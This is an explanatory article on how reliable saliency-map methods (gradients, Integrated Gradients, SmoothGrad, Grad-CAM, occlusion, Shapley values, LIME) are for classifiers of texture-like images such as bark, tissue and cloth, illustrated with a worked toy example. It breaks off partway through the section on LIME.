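# How reliable saliency maps are for image classifiers on texture-like images

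## What a saliency map claims and what makes an image texture-like

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score meant to show how much it mattered to a classifier's output for that image. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the picture, with warm colours for high scores. (The term also refers to maps that predict where a person will look first.) Developers show these maps beside a classifier's verdict as evidence for it. In mammography, as Jaheen notes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), readers take a map that highlights the lesion as a sign that the malignancy score is based on the cancer. That inference is easiest to follow when the evidence sits in one compact, visible place, which it often doesn't in images of bark, tissue or crystal surfaces.

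An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness and colour values of all the pixels and returns a score for each class, such as each of twenty tree species. The score before any conversion into a probability is called the logit. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret it as the amount of evidence for or against a class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score or, if there is only one score, decides by whether it exceeds a threshold.

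A classifier with a yes-or-no output usually converts its logit $z$ into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so logits of 0, 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.993 and 0.99995. If half of the evidence disappears and the logit drops from 10 to 5, the probability falls by less than one percentage point. A map of what changed the probability would show almost nothing, which is a good reason to explain the logit instead.

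The word "mattered" in the definition is ambiguous. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the oldest reading, which it credits to Simonyan and colleagues (2014), that a pixel matters if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. Samek and colleagues describe a second reading, in which a pixel matters if the score is sensitive to it and the pixel also differs from a reference value that stands for "nothing here". On a third reading, a region matters if covering it lowers the score. These readings can give different answers for the same classifier and image.

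What a saliency map explains also depends on which alternatives the class is compared with. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and separates "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". This distinction matters in practice for textures. The bark classifier in Côté's *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) makes most of its mistakes between species of the same genus, such as yellow and white birch. The structures that identify bark as birch may not be the ones that distinguish yellow from white, and a single heat map labelled "yellow birch" doesn't make clear which of the two it shows.

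### Faithful, plausible, localised

Suppose the method is fixed and the map is on the screen. People who call it "good" may mean any of three things.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the map marks what the classifier uses. Looking at the map can't establish this; it takes changing the input and observing the output. In the causal test described in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), deleting what the map highlights must change the score, and must change it more than deleting what is highlighted by a map made without the classifier.

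Plausibility is how right the map looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025), a paper on language models, takes the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and notes that a faithful explanation may also be hard for people to understand.

Localisation is the degree to which the map's scores fall inside a region that someone marked as relevant beforehand, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. A localisation score can be calculated from the finished map and the outline without running the classifier again, so the score alone can't show whether the classifier relies on the outlined region.

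Localisation and faithfulness do not always improve together. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, once normally and once with an added term that rewards maps for staying consistent when the image is cropped or flipped. With the added term, the share of cases in which the map's highest point fell inside the outlined tumour rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of the map's total score inside the outline rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. They then tested faithfulness in three ways, each time removing or restoring parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. The new training scored better on one test and worse on another, and both versions scored 0.57 on the third. This is a preprint with one dataset and one training seed,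 so the sizes of the gaps deserve little weight, but the better localisation clearly did not bring a consistent gain in faithfulness.

The same dataset has a known flaw that illustrates the point more clearly. Earlier work found that tumour type can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, because of anatomy and the way the slices were chosen. If a classifier relied on those cues, a faithful saliency map would highlight areas outside the tumour. A doctor would find the map implausible and its localisation score would be poor, but it would be the most useful map because it would expose the problem. A map that highlighted only the tumour would satisfy the doctor and score well, but it would be wrong about what the classifier used.

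### Texture

In image analysis, texture is a property of a region rather than of a single pixel. The survey *From BoW to CNN* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the organisation of basic elements that repeat across a region, with some variation in their appearance and position. The elements might be bricks, scales, fibres or cells. Textures range from perfectly regular, like a tiled floor, to purely random, like sand, and most real surfaces fall somewhere between. The statistics of the elements stay stable across the surface, including how many there are of each kind, how large they are and how closely they are packed.

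One classic way of classifying textures discards location. The program cuts an image into many small patches and describes each by a list of numbers. It matches each description to the nearest entry in a dictionary of typical elements, then counts how often each entry occurs. The classifier receives only these counts, so shuffling the patches doesn't change its answer. Liu and colleagues call this orderless aggregation and trace it partly to the psychologist Béla Julesz, who proposed in the early 1980s that rapid human vision cannot tell two textures apart if their elements occur at the same densities. It is slightly odd to ask where such a classifier found its evidence, because each patch affects the answer only through the dictionary entry it matches.

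Modern convolutional networks learn their own local features and can keep information about position, so testing is needed to tell whether a given network behaves like a patch counter.

The Describable Textures Dataset shows how varied textures can be. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) started from 98 English words for textures that earlier psychological work had collected. They dropped words that described surface shape ("corrugated") or nothing clearly visual ("messy"), merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiraled", and ended with 47 attributes, including banded, chequered, cobwebbed, cracked, freckled, honeycombed, knitted, scaly, veined and zigzagged. They gathered 120 images from the web for each attribute, 5,640 in all. Attributes differ from materials, since leaves and marble can both be veined, and one slab of marble can be both veined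 and cracked.

Cimpoi and colleagues kept images that a texture fills almost completely, so that nobody would have to find the texture before naming it. If someone outlines the relevant region in a photograph of banded cloth, the outline therefore runs round the whole frame. Every saliency map, even one of random noise, then has 100% of its scores inside the region, so localisation can't distinguish a good map from a bad one.

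An image is texture-like when its class depends more on the statistics of repeated or fine structure than on the outline of an object. The classification task matters as much as the picture. A close photograph of a birch trunk is texture-like when the task is to identify the species, but much less so when the task is to tell a tree from a lamp post.

### Repetition and low contrast

Two properties make such images hard to explain, and it is easy to run them together because they so often occur together.

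Repetition means that similar structure appears in many places in an image. It allows for distributed evidence, which is evidence for a class spread over many places so that no single place is needed. Whether evidence is distributed depends on the classifier as well as the image. A classifier could identify a chequered cloth from its top left corner alone, and its evidence would then be concentrated there even though the cloth is uniform.

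Low contrast is a small difference in brightness or colour between a structure and its surroundings. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a spot of brightness 130 on a background of 125 differs by about 2% of the range. Most people would overlook it. A classifier receives the numerical values and may have learned to weight that difference heavily, so how faint a structure looks is a poor guide to how much it affects the classifier's output.

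A black-and-white chequered cloth is repetitive but high in contrast, with hundreds of clearly visible squares. A single pale lump in a dense breast barely shows and appears in only one place, so it has low contrast but no repetition. Smooth grey bark on an overcast day is both repetitive and low in contrast. For the cloth, a map's scores have to be spread across many equally good places. For the lump, the map has to highlight one place that hardly differs from its neighbours, and a method that responds to strong edges may well mark something else.

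The practical cases mix the two in different proportions. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes the cues that identify bark as local and repetitive, so a classifier has to gather evidence over the whole view. Leaf disease, the subject of *AgroVisNet* (2026), can show as spots or discolouration across much of the blade. In microscope images of prostate tissue, the shape and spacing of many similar glands carry much of the information about a cancer's grade. A network can predict the strength of a pressed material from micrographs of its crystals. According to *Explainable Deep Learning for Uncovering Actionable Scientific Insights for Materials Discovery* (2020), that strength varies with crystal size, porosity and surface texture. But Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining neural network predictions of material strength* that knowing the important locations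 did not make it easy to tell which features there mattered. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, and can hide them. In photographs made entirely by a generative model, Kuturin and colleagues describe the evidence of synthesis as a statistic spread over the frame, which a viewer may be unable to see.

### The hundred-cell example

Real classifiers are too complicated for anyone to know the correct saliency map in advance, so it helps to consider a made-up case small enough to work out by hand.

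Take an image that holds 100 identical motifs in a ten-by-ten grid. Each motif counts as 1 while it is present and 0 once somebody removes it. Let $n$ be the number present. Two classifiers look for the same class:

$$z_A = 10 \cdot \frac{n}{100}, \qquad z_B = 10 \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{n}{40}\right).$$

Classifier A gives a logit proportional to the share of motifs present, while Classifier B gives its full logit once any 40 motifs are present.

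| Motifs present | Logit of Classifier A | Logit of Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 7 | 10 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both give 10 on the full image and differ only when motifs are missing.

Something like classifier B occurs in practice. Côté's bark classifier came within half a percentage point of its best accuracy with about a dozen patches per photograph, out of around 180 on average. The parallel is loose because this result is accuracy over many photographs, not the logit for one.

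The example does not specify the contrast of the motifs. They could be black on white or nearly invisible, and the logits would be the same as long as the classifiers detect them.

The 100 motifs in the full image are identical and neither formula depends on position, so swapping any two changes nothing. A correct map of each motif's importance must therefore give all 100 the same score. For Classifier B, a map could instead correctly mark a set of 40 motifs that suffices, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sets, and showing only one would suggest that those 40 places were special.

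So a saliency map that highlights every part of an image equally can be correct. Real classifiers can come close to using an image this evenly. When Côté's network learned how much weight to give each large patch of bark, the weights were as even as if 99% of the patches had shared them equally.

A heat map is a bad way to show equal or nearly equal scores. Plotting software commonly stretches its colours from the lowest score in a map to the highest. If rounding or noise makes the motifs' scores range from 0.099 to 0.101, one motif turns deep blue and another bright red, and the reader sees a hot spot where the scores differ by only 2%. If the scores are exactly equal, the map is a single colour, which looks the same as the output of a method that failed. Researchers tend to treat such maps as failures. Ali and colleagues call a near-uniform map for one palm species degenerate, and *AgroVisNet*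 uses the same word for both uniform and empty maps. That label would also apply to the correct map for Classifier A on the full image.

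## Making a gradient map of a textured image

Gradient methods take the least computation of any way to make a saliency map of a neural network. They use backpropagation, the procedure that trains such networks. Software works backwards from an output, layer by layer, and computes how fast that output would change with each of the network's weights or each pixel value. Training uses the rates for the weights, while a saliency map keeps the weights fixed and uses the rates for the pixel values.

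### The plain gradient

For a greyscale image with pixel values $x_i$ and a logit $z$, the simplest map is

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies using the gradient as a saliency map by analogy with a linear classifier. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass computes this gradient for every pixel.

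In the hundred-cell example, if each motif's presence can vary continuously from 0 to 1, classifier A's logit is 0.1 times the sum of the presences. Its gradient is therefore 0.1 at every motif, which is the correct even map. Classifier B needs only 40 motifs and the image has 100, so fading any one of them slightly doesn't change B's logit, and its gradient is 0 everywhere. The map is blank even though B's logit of 10 comes entirely from the motifs.

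This is usually called saturation, and it also occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, as an image fades in from a reference. The output for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so the gradient at the full image is small, but in a real network it is rarely exactly zero. The plotting software stretches the small remaining values over the full range of colours, and the resulting map can look as vivid as any other.

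The user has to decide whether to keep the signs of the gradients. Simonyan and colleagues dropped them by taking absolute values. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found signs useful for white digits on a black background, where a positive gradient always means evidence for the class. On ordinary photographs they got clearer maps from absolute values, possibly because a bright ball on a dark background gives positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones.

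Suppose a classifier measures the contrast between the light and dark stripes of a cloth. Brightening a light stripe raises the logit and brightening a dark one lowers it, so the gradient alternates between positive and negative values, for example +0.1 and −0.1. A signed map therefore shows the stripes, while a map of absolute values is uniform across the cloth. If the software averages the gradient over several stripes before taking the absolute value, the positive and negative values cancel and the cloth doesn't show up in the map.

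Gradients in different colour channels can cancel in the same way. A classifier of diseased leaves might respond to red minus green, with gradients of +0.1 in red and −0.1 in green at each spot. Adding the gradients across channels gives 0, while taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 0.1.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's own value gives

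$$M_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear classifier, multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives exactly what that pixel adds to the score, which is a good argument for this method. The resulting map also tends to look sharper than a map of the gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map when the gradient has none.

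On a texture, multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can make the whole map resemble the image. If bark has ridges of brightness 0.80 and fissures of 0.10, and the classifier's gradient is the same at every pixel, the ridges score eight times as high as the fissures. The heat map then looks like a false-colour photograph of the bark, which a viewer would probably find convincing. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the multiplier carries the image's structure into the map, and advises users to compare the map with and without it.

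Pixels with the value zero get no score, and preprocessing determines which pixels have that value. If black is 0, black pixels never show on the map. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average image before training, so in their network zero corresponds to an average colour. The same formula applied to the same photograph would then give no score to average grey pixels and a large score to black ones. The choice of zero point is therefore an implicit choice of reference image.

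### Integrated Gradients and the reference image

Integrated Gradients makes that choice explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference image $r$, fade from it to the real image in small steps, and average the gradient along the way. They then multiply by how far each pixel has travelled:

$$M_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(r + \alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

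The scores add up to $z(x) - z(r)$, the difference between the logits of the image and the reference. The paper calls this property completeness. It shows how the method handles saturation with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat after $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, but the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

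Classifier B is the same function on a larger scale. As the motifs fade in together from an empty grid, its gradient is 0.25 at every motif until they are 40% present, then 0. The average is 0.1, so each motif scores 0.1, the total is 10, and the map is no longer blank. However, Classifier A's motifs also score 0.1 each, so the two classifiers now have identical maps, although removing 60 motifs would lower A's output by six points and leave B's unchanged. More computing wouldn't fix this, because any method that gives identical motifs equal scores adding up to 10 has to give 0.1 to each.

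Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the number of steps each time by comparing the total with the logit difference. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference. For Classifier B, four equally spaced steps give a total of 6.25 instead of 10, because only one of them lands on the slope. With 51 steps the total is 9.80.

B's score accumulates entirely in the first 40% of the path, while the motifs are still faint, and the Inception V4 plot has a similar shape. With a black reference, every image on the path is a darker copy of the texture with proportionally weaker contrast. The map may therefore depend mostly on how the classifier responds to very dark copies, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

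The factor $(x_i - r_i)$ has the largest effect on low contrast. The table shows its value for three pixels and three plain references, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Reference | Black pixel, 0.00 | Grey pixel, 0.52 | Bright pixel, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Grey, 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| White, 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.48 | −0.10 |

If the average gradients are equal, the scores are proportional to these numbers, so they change with the reference even though the classifier stays the same. With the grey reference, the pixel at 0.52 gets one twentieth of the score of the pixel at 0.90. With the black reference, the ratio is about 1 to 1.7, and a black pixel scores zero. With the white reference, the pixel at 0.52 gets nearly five times the score of the pixel at 0.90, with the sign of both scores reversed.

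The twentyfold gap may be correct. If the background really is 0.50, a spot of 0.52 differs from "no spot" by 0.02, and the map correctly shows what that difference contributed. If the classifier had learned to weight the spot twenty times as heavily, the spot would get the same score as the bright pixel. With the black reference, the score also counts the brightness that the spot shares with the background. If the gradients are equal, a spot of 0.52 and a background of 0.50 then score within 4% of each other, so the spot is barely visible on the map.

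A blurred copy of the image is a popular alternative reference. It removes fine structure and keeps the local brightness, so a small faint spot is compared with its own surroundings. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that it favours high-frequency detail, meaning pixels that differ from their neighbours. On textures, the width of the blur determines which patterns can receive a score. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 8 pixels wipes out smooth stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, but leaves about 88% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 100. Because these coarse stripes remain in the reference, only the 12% of their contrast that the blur removed can contribute to their score.

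Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the logit at the reference is near zero. A black image usually passes this check for an object classifier. A texture classifier, however, may have a class for smooth surfaces, and a plain grey image could score highly for that class. Averaging the maps over many references, such as random training images, avoids dependence on a single colour but needs more computation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* does not name a best reference. It seems safer to compute the map with two or three references and trust only what stays the same across the maps.

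The sign of a score can be informative here too. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the rims of the lesions got positive scores and the interiors got negative ones. A map of absolute values would have hidden this difference and shown solid patches.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs are often speckled. Smilkov and colleagues took one pixel of an image and followed its gradient while they added noise too weak for a person to see. The gradient swung sharply, although the predicted class stayed the same. They suggest that much of the speckle is local fluctuation of this kind, and average it away by adding fresh random noise to $n$ copies of the image:

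$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial z(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The user picks the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies $n$. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, on photographs of objects. They saw the most improvement where the object stood against a uniform background, and left open whether noise acts differently on different textures.

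SmoothGrad does not help with saturation. If every motif's presence varies by 0.2 in the hundred-cell example, the variations mostly offset each other, and the total varies by only about 2 around 100. It stays far above 40, so Classifier B's map remains blank.

The recommended noise is large compared with low-contrast features. The faint spot of 130 on 125 differs from its background by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise of 0.10 is five times that. A classifier that pools a spot of 100 pixels can still detect it, because averaging over them cuts the noise to 0.01. A hairline crack may have too few pixels to average, and the map then describes the classifier's response to images in which noise hides the crack. The amount of noise also depends on whether "range" means the image's own range or the full scale. On smooth grey bark with values between 0.45 and 0.55, 10% of the image's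 own range is 0.01, while 10% of the full scale is 0.10.

*AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to noisy copies of the image whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. This problem is worse for high-contrast textures. In an image of cloth with pure black and pure white squares, half of the noisy values at every pixel are out of range, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in a mid-grey image with noise of 0.15.

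### Colour scaling

Averaging gradients over randomly noised copies of an image also leaves small differences that a colour scale can exaggerate. Suppose a classifier is equally sensitive to all 100 motifs in an image, with a true gradient of 0.1 for each, but each motif's gradient varies independently by about 3% from one noisy copy to the next. After 50 copies, the averages still vary by about 0.4%, so the lowest and highest of the 100 will be near 0.099 and 0.101.

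The usual stretch from the lowest score to the highest puts a score $s$ on the colour scale at

$$c = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

Here all the variation across the range from 0 to 1 is sampling noise. If the scale starts at zero instead, using $s/s_{\max}$, the same scores fall between 0.98 and 1, and the map is nearly one colour. Another quick check is to run the method again with new random noise, because false hot spots change position.

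Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black, and they recommend capping scores at the 99th percentile. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives about 500 pixels the same top colour. Capping does not remove the false hot spots described above, because those maps have no outliers. Printing the lowest and highest scores beside the map would help readers recognise both those hot spots and maps where a saturated classifier's small gradients have been stretched across the full colour range. Few published heat maps seem to include these numbers.

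### Grad-CAM and its resolution

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the logit over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight, and add up the weighted maps:

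$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The method averages the gradients over all positions, so they determine only how much weight each feature gets. The bright areas of the map depend on where the features are present. If a network has a feature for ridged bark and the bark fills the frame, the formula should give an even map. If a network behaved like Classifier B and reached its ceiling after this layer, the feature weights would be zero and the map would be blank.

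The grid is coarse because many networks halve the width of the image five times, which reduces 224 pixels to 7. Each of the 49 grid cells then corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels in both directions appears 16 times inside that square. A Grad-CAM map from that layer can't show which of the 16 repeats mattered, or whether the classifier used the motifs or the gaps between them. In the hundred-cell example, each grid cell would cover about two motifs.

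Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, filling 50,176 pixels from 49 numbers, so the smooth contours between the cells add no information. In most deep networks, each value in the last layer also depends on a much wider area of the image than its own cell.

An earlier layer gives a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide, or 28 by 28 cells, each 8 pixels wide. But Selvaraju and colleagues report that in residual networks, a common type of convolutional network, the maps distinguish less well between classes the earlier the layer is, which is a serious problem for a classifier that must tell yellow birch from white birch. They also offer a sharper version that multiplies the Grad-CAM map by Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient that can change little when a network's weights are scrambled. They report that Guided Backpropagation looks nearly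 the same for different classes, so the fine detail in the combined picture would be much the same for both birches.

The $\max(0,\cdot)$ in the formula removes evidence against the class, so a feature that counts against yellow birch can't appear in the yellow birch map, and a map whose sums are all negative comes out empty. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got worse without the $\max(0,\cdot)$.

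Even a uniform texture may not give a uniform Grad-CAM map. Networks usually pad the border of the image with zeros, so cells at the edge of the map receive different input from those in the middle, and 24 of the map's 49 cells lie on the edge. Stretching the map over the full colour range can make that difference look like a frame or a central blob.

### Fine patterns that come from the network

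Maps computed back to the pixels don't have this resolution limit, but their fine detail has another source of error, which looks a lot like texture.

Networks shrink the image by moving their filters more than one pixel at a time, and the size of this step is called the stride. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. If all filter weights are equal and every output counts the same, the gradient at pixel 3 is twice that at pixel 2. In two dimensions the factors multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the resulting checkerboards, mainly in generated images but also in gradients.

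Max pooling, another way of shrinking the image, keeps only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient is passed back through the network, all of it goes to the pixel that supplied that value. In an even texture, which pixel has the largest value may be arbitrary. If a block holds 0.500, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the second pixel gets the whole gradient. Average pooling would give each pixel a quarter.

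*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much fine-grained variation a ResNet50's gradient contains at each layer. The variation jumped at the pooling steps. An untrained network showed much the same profile, so training can't be the cause, and replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the variation.

These grids are correct derivatives. In the stride example, changing pixel 3 moves the output twice as much as changing pixel 2. But the same grid would appear for any picture, so it can't be used to learn about the cloth or bark in this one. A viewer can dismiss a regular speckle on a photograph of a dog, because dogs don't have one, but could mistake it for the weave on a photograph of cloth. Repeated halving can leave grids that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels, so a weave that repeats every 8 pixels would have the same period as one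 of them.

Shifting the photograph by a pixel and computing the map again can separate the cloth's pattern from a grid caused by the strides. The cloth's pattern moves with the photograph, while the grid stays where it was. Odena and colleagues note that, similarly, moving the image between steps cancels some of the checkerboard in pictures made by following gradients. The test is less clear for max pooling, because the pixels it selects depend on both the image and the position of the blocks.

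Filtering is the more common remedy. Muzellec and colleagues remove every component of the gradient finer than a cut-off, which they tune for each network and method. They score the maps by removing and restoring pixels in the order each map ranks them. On 1,280 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of mostly object images, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28, SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37 and Integrated Gradients' from 0.24 to 0.31. The score fell from 0.36 to 0.35 for VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad that maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies. The gains are partly due to the design, because they chose the cut-off that maximised this same score, though on different photographs. Filtering hardly changed the results on a second measure of faithfulness. Muzellec and colleagues attribute that to a bias in the measure, on which random fine-grained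 maps scored 0.31 and random coarse ones 0.14.

They also found that the filtered gradient predicts small changes in the network's output almost as well as the full gradient, and concluded that the fine components are mostly noise. This is good evidence for object photographs, but much weaker evidence for classifiers that depend on fine texture, because the components that the filter removes may contain the useful signal.

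In one of their examples, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. A pattern with an 8-pixel period repeats 28 times across a 224-pixel image, so the filter removes it from the gradient. The striped cloth from earlier had gradients alternating between +0.1 and −0.1, and filtering would reduce them to almost zero if the stripes repeated every 8 pixels. The filtered map has a resolution of roughly 22 pixels, not much better than Grad-CAM's.

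Another option is to smooth the network instead of the map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced max pooling and sharp-cornered activation functions with smoother versions, and one measure of the maps' error fell substantially. Smoothing the network keeps fine detail that filtering the map would remove. But the map then explains the altered network, so it is weak evidence about the classifier in use unless the two networks' logits match on the images in question.

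## Making a perturbation map of a textured image

Perturbation methods change part of an image, run the classifier again and record how its output changes. They use only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they also work on an online service whose network outsiders can't inspect. Because they remove whole regions instead of slightly changing pixel values, they can sometimes work where saturation leaves gradient maps blank. They take more computing time, since every altered image needs its own run. The user also has to decide which pixels to remove together and what to replace them with.

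### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one patch at a time and scores the patch by how far the logit falls:

$$M_i = z(x) - z(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the image with patch $i$ covered. The patches usually overlap. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, divide each fall by the area of the patch and average the results over all patches that contain a given pixel.

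Samek and colleagues used patches 32 pixels wide and moved them 16 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 169 runs if the patches stay inside the frame. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used patches 64 pixels wide in steps of 8, which takes 441 runs. Halving the step to make a finer map roughly quadruples the number of runs.

In the hundred-cell example, covering one motif lowers classifier A's logit from 10 to 9.9 and leaves classifier B's at 10. Every motif therefore scores 0.1 for A and 0 for B. B's blank map is easy to misread, because B's decision depends entirely on the motifs. Its logit stays at 10 with up to 60 motifs covered, then falls by 0.25 for each additional one.

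A larger patch doesn't help much. A patch of seven by seven motifs covers 49 and still doesn't lower B's logit. A patch of eight by eight covers 64 and lowers the logit to 9, but it fits into the grid in only nine positions, and the logit is the same in each. A patch large enough to show that B relies on the motifs therefore covers most of the image. The 64-pixel patches above cover about 8% of a photograph, so they would give a blank map for a real classifier whose logit didn't fall when 60% of a texture was covered.

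Some evidence suggests milder redundancy in real networks. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis by Sakowicz (2022), reports an experiment that removed parts of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in the order their saliency maps ranked them. With one of the mapping methods and a ResNet50, the average probability during removal was 0.096 for photographs with one object of the class and 0.132 for those with five or more. Sakowicz compares the extra objects to redundant infrastructure. Objects in the crowded photographs were also much smaller, so repetition may not fully explain the difference.

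### Shapley values

Occlusion gives B's motifs zero because it removes each one from an otherwise complete image. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a motif's effect over every possible set of other motifs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-1-|S|)!}{|P|!}\,\big(z(S\cup\{i\}) - z(S)\big).$$

Here $P$ is the set of all motifs, $S$ is a subset of $P$ that excludes motif $i$, and $z(S)$ is the logit when only the motifs in $S$ are present. The formula gives the average rise in the logit from adding motif $i$, taken over all orders in which the motifs can be added to an empty image.

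For classifier A, the rise is always 0.1. For classifier B, it is 0.25 if the motif is among the first 40 added and 0 otherwise. A given motif is among the first 40 in 40% of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, the same as for classifier A.

Samek and colleagues list four properties that only Shapley values satisfy all at once. The scores add up to the total, features that play the same role get the same score, a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and a feature's score for the sum of two classifiers is the sum of its scores for each. If 100 features have equal scores that add up to 10, each must score 0.1, as with Integrated Gradients.

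The two scores for B are compatible because they measure different things. The occlusion score of 0 means that removing any one motif leaves B's logit unchanged. The Shapley value of 0.1 is each motif's equal share of the logit that the motifs produce together. The 0 therefore doesn't imply that B's logit is independent of the motifs, and the 0.1 doesn't imply that removing one would lower the logit by 0.1.

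The two methods agree for an additive classifier such as A, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount. This suggests a quick check for redundancy, which is to divide the image into patches that don't overlap, add up the falls in score from covering each patch alone, and compare the sum with the fall from covering the whole image. For A both numbers are 10, while for B the sum is 0 and the fall from covering the whole image is 10.

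Exact Shapley values for 100 motifs would need about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ runs, one for every subset. Practical versions such as Kernel SHAP sample some of the subsets and fit a linear model to the outputs. Sampling causes more error when the classifier is redundant. With 100 random orders, or about 10,000 runs, A's scores are exact, but B's vary by about 0.012 around the true 0.1. The lowest and highest of B's 100 scores will be near 0.07 and 0.13, a difference large enough to create convincing hot spots on a perfectly even texture.

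### Patch size and the period of the pattern

Suppose a cloth has a thin dark line every 8 pixels, and a classifier's logit falls by the same amount for each line a patch covers. A patch 12 pixels wide covers one line in some positions and two in others, so the drop in the logit can double when the patch moves by a few pixels. The map then varies because of how the patch fits the pattern. A patch 16 pixels wide always covers two lines, so it gives an even map.

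The step size also affects the scores. If the 12-pixel patch moves 8 pixels at a time, it always lands at the same point in the pattern, so the map looks even. But shifting the photograph by a few pixels could double every score.

A patch much smaller than a motif causes a different problem. Covering a quarter of a brick leaves a damaged brick, so the score measures the classifier's response to damage. Sakowicz describes a related effect called feature slicing. In a photograph of several goldfish, placing the border between two mask cells across the highest-scoring fish lowered its score, and another fish then had the highest score.

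The safest patch is therefore a whole number of periods wide. Comparing the image with shifted copies of itself reveals the period, because the match is best when the shift equals one period. Bark has no exact period, so a patch several ridges wide is a reasonable substitute. A second map made with a different patch size shows how much the result depends on patch size.

### LIME and the borders of superpixels

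LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. It then hides random sets of superpixels, many at a time, and runs the classifier on each altered image. Next, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output based on which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to altered images closer to the original. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in this model.

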